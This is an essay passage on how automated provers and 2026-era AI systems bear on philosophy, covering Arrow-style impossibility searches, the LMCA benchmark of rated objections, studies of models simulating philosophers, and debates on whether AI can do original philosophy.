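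Branden Fitelson and Zalta had already used a simpler program to find an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a published paper had left to the reader as an exercise. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta had also used one to find that just one of the three premises in their reconstruction of Anselm's eleventh-century ontological argument was enough to prove the conclusion.

### Searching for impossibility theorems

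Arrow's theorem covers any finite number of voters and any number of alternatives above two, so no program can check every case. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, proved by hand that it is enough to check the case of two voters and three alternatives. Suppose a rule satisfied Arrow's conditions in a larger case. We could get a rule for one voter fewer by making two voters always agree, and a rule for one alternative fewer by putting one at the bottom of every ranking and ignoring it. Tang and Lin showed that, with a suitable choice of voters or alternative, the smaller rule also satisfies the conditions. Repeating these steps would produce such a rule for two voters and three alternatives, so if none exists there, none exists for any larger case.

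If we leave out ties, as Tang and Lin did, two voters can rank three alternatives in 6 × 6 = 36 ways. A rule assigns one of six social rankings to each, so there are 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸. The program built rules up piece by piece and abandoned each one as soon as it violated unanimity or independence, so it didn't have to list them all. In less than a second it found the only two rules that satisfy both conditions, dictatorship by the first voter and dictatorship by the second. When Tang and Lin required only independence, so few rules remained that they could examine each one, which led them to a new theorem that implies Arrow's.

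Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, automated the search for such theorems. They studied how someone who can rank single outcomes should rank sets of outcomes when they don't know which member of a set they will get. Two principles look very plausible. Under *dominance*, adding something better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding something worse than everything in it makes it worse. Under *independence*, if one set is better than another, adding the same new item to both does not reverse their order. In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that these principles conflict if there are at least six outcomes.

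1. The two principles imply that any set is exactly as good as the set of just its best and worst members.
2. Suppose {3} is better than {2, 5}. Add 6 to both. By independence, {3, 6} is at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. By the first step, {3, 4, 5, 6} is then at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But dominance says that adding 2 improves the set. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}.
3. By dominance, {3} is better than {3, 4}, which is better than {4}. So {2, 5} is better than {4}. Add 1 to both. Then {1, 2, 5} is at least as good as {1, 4}, and by the first step {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But dominance says that adding 5 makes the set worse.

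Geist and Endriss took 20 principles from the literature and tested their roughly one million combinations on up to eight outcomes. They had proved by hand that, for principles of a certain logical form, any conflict that arises with a few outcomes also arises with more. The search produced 84 impossibility theorems, each with no unnecessary principles. Some were known or followed easily from known results, but others were new. One theorem shows that four principles conflict, although economists had claimed in a 2000 publication that they were consistent. Another economist corrected the mistake in 2003 but did not prove that the principles conflict.

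### The mathematics of 2026

These programs search by fixed rules within axioms that a person supplies. The AI systems that began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026 are much more general. In May a model at OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats this as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. By July another model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

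On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with 337 results on open problems, some of them in mathematical logic. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) quotes the company's statement that the average result took about three hours of computing, and complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's complaint that the writing was too bad to read without help from an AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder 2026) describes how AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20 an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

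AI systems can evidently help to find difficult proofs as well as refutations. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, so settling it took a proof rather than a counterexample. Help with refutations suits philosophy, where most of the agreed results are refutations. Help with proofs is less useful there, because philosophers usually lack a set of premises that everyone accepts, and skill at proving theorems does not supply one.

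### Strohmaier's case for philosophy at scale

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks existing AI is good enough to change philosophy. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) starts from the fact that philosophical questions in different fields depend on each other. An answer in metaphysics may rest on claims about language, knowledge or physics that no single person has time to follow up. AI systems could find the relevant claims, formalize published theories in large numbers, and use other programs to look for counterexamples. This requires only the limited inventiveness that AI has already shown in mathematics, and more spending on computing would improve the results. Strohmaier expects the most from decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology, which studies knowledge and belief with logic and probability. In less exact fields,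 he thinks AI could map which combinations of views withstand criticism.

Strohmaier admits that no well-documented case yet exists of AI solving a philosophical problem. Leo-II's discovery is not really an exception, since it exposed a mistake in one formulation of an argument for God's existence but did not settle whether God exists. Still, Weinberg points out that some philosophical questions can be solved in principle, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a judgment about a case. He adds that most solutions philosophers offer depend on assumptions, stated or not, and he expects AI to be good at working out what follows from what.

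The weakest part of Strohmaier's plan is formalizing theories. A counterexample to a formal theory counts against a philosopher only if the formal theory captures what the philosopher meant, and Gödel's manuscript shows how uncertain that can be even when the author was a great logician. Benzmüller and Scott found that the contradiction can be removed without Scott's clause, by stipulating that the empty property does not necessarily imply anything. Programs can explore the consequences of both repairs, but they can't prove which one Gödel would have chosen. Formalizing an ordinary book of philosophy may involve dozens of such choices, and the author can answer almost any counterexample by rejecting one of them.

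### What programs could have done for Frege, Ayer and Arrow

Frege's system was explicit enough for a machine to search. Russell refuted it by choosing a strange concept and asking whether a certain object falls under it. Leo-II did much the same with the empty property. Benzmüller and Scott report that Leo-II also quickly proves a version of Cantor's theorem, whose proof uses the same technique as Russell's paradox. A modern prover would therefore very probably have found the contradiction in Basic Law V before Frege's second volume went to press. But that proof could not have settled whether Frege should restrict his logic, replace the law or give up logicism, and philosophers still disagree about that.

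Church's refutation of Ayer would have been even easier to automate. Church's formula combines three observation statements with an arbitrary statement *S*. There are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways for the truth of a formula to depend on the truth of four statements, so a program could try them all. Someone would first have to see that Ayer's definition could be tested by such a search, and then judge that a definition has failed if it counts "The Absolute is lazy" as meaningful, which logic doesn't require but Ayer would have accepted.

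A program can prove the small case of Arrow's theorem, and the AI systems of 2026 could probably prove Tang and Lin's reduction as well. Arrow's choice of conditions was more original. A program could generate conditions endlessly, but most of the resulting theorems would interest nobody. Geist and Endriss avoided this by using principles that economists already cared about. Even after a computer has checked Arrow's proof, we still have to decide whether independence is a reasonable demand, and whether the lack of a perfect rule means there is no will of the people.

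Mathematicians also have to make choices of this kind. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anyone could say whether it was solved (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In philosophy, finding the right version often takes most of the effort. A proof checker can verify every theorem about Turing machines, but not the Church–Turing thesis, which links them to human calculation.

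## How well AI systems handle philosophical argument

Gettier's argument depends on a judgment about whether Smith has knowledge, and Kripke's examples depend on judgments about what could have been water or Elizabeth II. A proof checker can't certify these judgments, determine whether a new distinction is worth drawing, or identify the weakest premise of an argument. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will attempt all of these tasks when asked, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do them.

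### Rating objections instead of answers

Researchers can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, but there are no agreed answers on free will or utilitarianism. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore rated objections instead of conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it breaks down when an infinite amount of welfare is at stake. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that Bob's objection is sensible, that objections from trolley cases are more central, and that Bob's objection is irrelevant if Alice was only defending the theory for finite cases.

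This work became LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a benchmark created by a team at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, it has 560 short texts that defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them, and 2,140 expert ratings. Experts rate each argument on seven dimensions, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, whether its claims are correct, and how good it is overall.

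One of the texts praises approval voting, partly on the grounds that people can vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critic imagines a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If this voter is sure that C will lose, approving only A is better, so the voter has to think about strategy. Four raters found the criticism almost entirely correct, but it attacks only one of several points in the text, and they gave it about 0.3 out of 1 overall.

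A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. The creators estimate from these raters' disagreements that the highest achievable score is about 85.

Cooper and colleagues used a different measure in September 2025. Whenever a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, they penalized it by the difference between their human ratings. Random ordering produced an average penalty of 0.173. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 0.080, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.090, while a few small models did no better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did better. All of these models are now over a year old, so current ones probably do better.

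Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference, and for one model the penalty rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it does not carry over to philosophy. If so, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well a model judges philosophical arguments.

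One of the largest mistakes by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, concerned an argument that is supposed to derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that line 1 already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because we can report a moral belief without making a moral claim, just as we can say "if stealing is wrong" without condemning stealing. Three experts scored the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. A better objection is that line 2 is not purely factual, since it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The experts scored that one at least 0.95. Cooper and colleagues call the model's mistake fairly typical, and found that showing models some examples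 first prevents some mistakes of this kind.

The benchmark has weaknesses that its creators acknowledge. Most of the long critiques they wrote are strong, and a disproportionate number of the weak ones came from language models, so a model could score well by recognizing the writing style. In the 2025 version, Cooper also rated nearly every critique, so agreeing with the experts largely meant agreeing with one person. Judging objections to utilitarianism very well also doesn't require knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

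### Simulated philosophers

People may also ask a model which philosophical results are settled. A good answer must reflect how much philosophers disagree. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialties and where they took their PhDs. They asked each model to answer the 2020 PhilPapers Survey as each philosopher would, then compared the models' answers with the views the philosophers had reported on their profiles.

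The average variance of the philosophers' real answers to a question was between 1.4 and 2.4 times that of the models' answers. On ten questions, including the one about how much philosophical knowledge there is, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it answered for.

The models also stereotyped philosophers by specialty. In the full survey, the strongest correlation between a philosopher's background and a view was 0.29. GPT-5.1 produced a correlation of 0.93 between specializing in the philosophy of biology and holding a biological view of personal identity, although the survey found no significant link. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favor an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the average difference in the simulations was 69 points. The models' answers to different questions were also too strongly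 correlated. Six underlying dimensions explained 22% of the variation in the real philosophers' answers and between 28% and 34% in the models'.

The method probably explains part of this. Shi and Haupt set the models to give the most likely answer every time. Two thirds of philosophers accept atheism, so a model with no other information would label every philosopher an atheist, even if its estimate of the percentage were correct. The same setting can turn a slight tendency among specialists into a uniform answer. The real philosophers had also answered only about a fifth of the questions, which makes the comparison less exact. Shi and Haupt retrained one model on answers from the 2009 survey. This made the links between its answers more realistic, but the number of questions on which it gave every philosopher the same answer rose from seven to 15.

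In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a model imitate over 500 physicists and philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements such as "Electrons exist." The average imitated and real answers differed by only a few percent, but the imitated views were more coherent. In the economics study *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models usually agreed with the consensus, but did worse where the economists were divided.

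Errors of this kind can distort judgments about what is settled. Nearly a quarter of the philosophers who answered the 2020 question about knowledge favored justified true belief, so if a model's simulated philosophers all rejected it, Gettier's result would look more widely accepted than it is. It is safer to ask a model for the survey figures and check them than to have it simulate the respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulate it.

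Asking several models may not help much either. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models picking out the important sentences in a text agreed with each other several times more than with human readers. Philosophy may be different, but Condorcet's theorem about majorities assumes that voters judge independently, and models that learned from much the same text probably don't.

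### Attempts at original philosophy

The AI Philosophy Competition, organized by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, tests whether AI can write good philosophy as well as judge it. Entrants could submit up to three original essays by October 31, 2026. An AI had to write most of each essay, though people could guide it, and entrants had to explain how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Branden Fitelson, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The winning essays will show what AI can do at its best when a skilled person chooses what to submit, but not how often the same systems write bad philosophy or whether the essays' conclusions are true.

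The judges will know that the essays are mostly AI-generated, which may affect their opinions. For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025. The participants at first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally argued that it could not really do philosophy. As they came to recognize its skill with formal reasoning, they put more weight on things they thought it lacked, such as a body, values of its own and responsibility for what it says.

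Participants also rated anonymous answers by people and an AI system. The 2025 version of the study reports that they thought the AI's answers lacked originality. The version published in 2026 reports nearly the opposite, that in the blind ratings they credited AI with the kinds of originality people associate with human philosophers. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) suggests that the participants may have been moving the goalposts, but also gives the researchers' kinder explanation, that the study made them think harder about what philosophy is. With 16 participants and two conflicting reports, the ratings are weak evidence of how original the AI was. The interviews are better evidence that philosophers may not accept good answers as a sign of philosophical ability.

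Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building a system called Pensatura to do philosophical research. In articles published in 2021 and 2023, they argued that AI could transform philosophy by supporting human philosophers. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, now thinks they were not optimistic enough. The working prototype looks up sources, develops arguments and considers objections, and it saves the results so that later inquiries can build on or challenge them. It also uses Lean to check arguments it has formalized.

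For each argument, Pensatura records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own supporting reasons and objections. This design seems sensible because many disputes about famous results are about how the premises support the conclusion. In the argument against Hilbert's program, for example, the system could record Gödel's theorem as proved and still list objections to the claim that Peano arithmetic can reproduce every finitary proof. But a clear record of a disputed premise doesn't make the premise harder to deny.

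Clay wants to offer "philosophy on demand" to people with decisions to make, such as an AI company deciding how much authority to give a system that helped design its own tests. For now, the prototype covers only philosophical questions about AI research. Clay is asking philosophers to help define success, so it is too early to say how good the prototype's answers are. Weinberg finds the project interesting but doubts that the point of philosophy is to produce answers.

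A more modest use of AI is to show people what their own views assume. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes a tool that lays out the assumptions behind a philosophical position and the positions that different assumptions would lead to. Five students revised short essays after using it. One reversed their answer, and another rewrote the essay to separate different readings of the question. Five people are too few to show that the tool improves essays, and the students might have made similar changes after talking to a friend.

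### Carlsmith on unfamiliar cases

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks that AI systems will need philosophical skill to behave safely. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith 2026), he starts by noting that philosophers often take a concept we apply easily in familiar cases and ask how it applies in strange ones. They propose a general account, test it on examples such as Gettier's, and revise either the account or their verdicts until the two fit. AI systems face a similar problem in situations unlike those they were trained on.

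An AI system might have an idea of harm or consent that matches ours in training but differs in a world that AI has changed. Gettier's cases illustrate this danger. Someone who had learned to use "knowledge" to mean justified true belief would agree with the rest of us about nearly every ordinary example, and we might not notice the difference until a Gettier case came up. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to extend our concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy."

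Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be able to do this kind of philosophy eventually, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. People find it especially hard to evaluate philosophy, and ethics in particular, so developers may not notice when a system reasons in a way they would reject on reflection. There may also be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, in which case greater intelligence alone would not lead a system to extend it as people would. But Carlsmith does not think safety requires an AI's values to be exactly right.

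It is harder to say what people would endorse on reflection than this account may suggest. Philosophers have reflected on knowledge for decades, and some still think that Smith knows. A developer who wants an AI to handle such a case as people would on reflection has to decide whose reflection to follow.

### Whether better arguments would bring agreement

In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, on Brian Leiter's philosophy blog, Dan Kaufman argues against the idea that philosophers are trying to accumulate truths and that it therefore does not matter whether a person or a machine finds them. He points out that philosophers have disagreed about every major subject for millennia. He also thinks philosophy resembles literature, because it expresses a person's outlook, and that subjects such as beauty and obligation presuppose feelings that AI lacks.

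Kaufman is right that the big questions remain open, but it doesn't follow that philosophers have learned nothing. One commenter, like Russell, argued that solved problems leave philosophy, and gave the example of whether matter is made of atoms. Another suggested that some disagreement comes from mediocre work and from the rewards for being contrarian, and that AI might one day help people find the best work. It is unclear why an argument about obligation would need an author with feelings, since a reader with feelings can judge whether the premises are plausible.

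A bigger problem for optimists is that philosophers can often deny a premise without giving up much, as Chalmers says, and better arguments from the same premise won't stop them. Even if an AI made the best possible case for the neo-logicist argument that numbers exist, critics could still reject the argument for the same reason.

However, AI could help to show that denying a premise requires giving up more, or achieves less, than people thought. For example, rejecting Gettier's assumption about deduction looks less useful once someone has thought of a case like the robot dog. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, commenting on Kaufman's post, described much of philosophy as a kind of search in which philosophers vary a view and try one objection after another, and expected AI to excel at it.

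There is already some evidence that AI can do the groundwork for philosophy. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Max Noichl doubted that the models of the time could produce good philosophy by themselves, but he used one to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers and record whether each author supported or opposed them. The resulting map separated groups of papers on opposite sides of some familiar disputes. Readers can check a map like this against the papers, and they can check a new counterexample or distinction by thinking about it. For example, they can work out that "Obama actually won the 2008 election" is necessary but not knowable a priori, regardless of who first pointed it out.

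When a verdict on a case is supposed to be evidence, it matters more who gives it. A model that says Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's example may be repeating the many discussions of Gettier in its training text. New cases would be a better test, but it is not obvious which answers to count as correct. In the case of Peter's stolen watch, for example, most ordinary people rejected the standard philosophical verdict. A model trained to agree with philosophers would presumably give the standard verdict, and we would learn nothing new about knowledge from its answer.

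Human philosophers also learn verdicts from their teachers, but researchers can put Gettier's cases to people who have never studied philosophy, as Machery and his colleagues did in many countries. They could try something similar with AI by training a model on text that excludes all discussion of Gettier and the definition of knowledge. The model would still have learned the word "know" from people, as everyone does. Its verdict would be some evidence about what our use of the word implies, though someone like Weatherson could still ask why that should outweigh a good theory.

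Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) gives a related reason for caution. If a respected colleague wrote an article, readers have some reason to take it seriously, but a colleague who only approved a model's draft has put less expert judgment into it. This matters most when readers can't easily check the argument themselves.

Training models to do better raises the same problem. A mathematician who works on AI pointed out in a comment on Kaufman's post that developers can grade mathematics and code automatically, but not philosophy. They could use expert ratings like those in LMCA instead, but a model trained on such ratings would learn what the raters approve of, including their mistakes. If many philosophers then relied on a few such models, their views might converge because they were getting the same advice. More arguments would then count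 as decisive in Chalmers's sense, since more premises would seem undeniable to the whole community, even if the arguments were no better.
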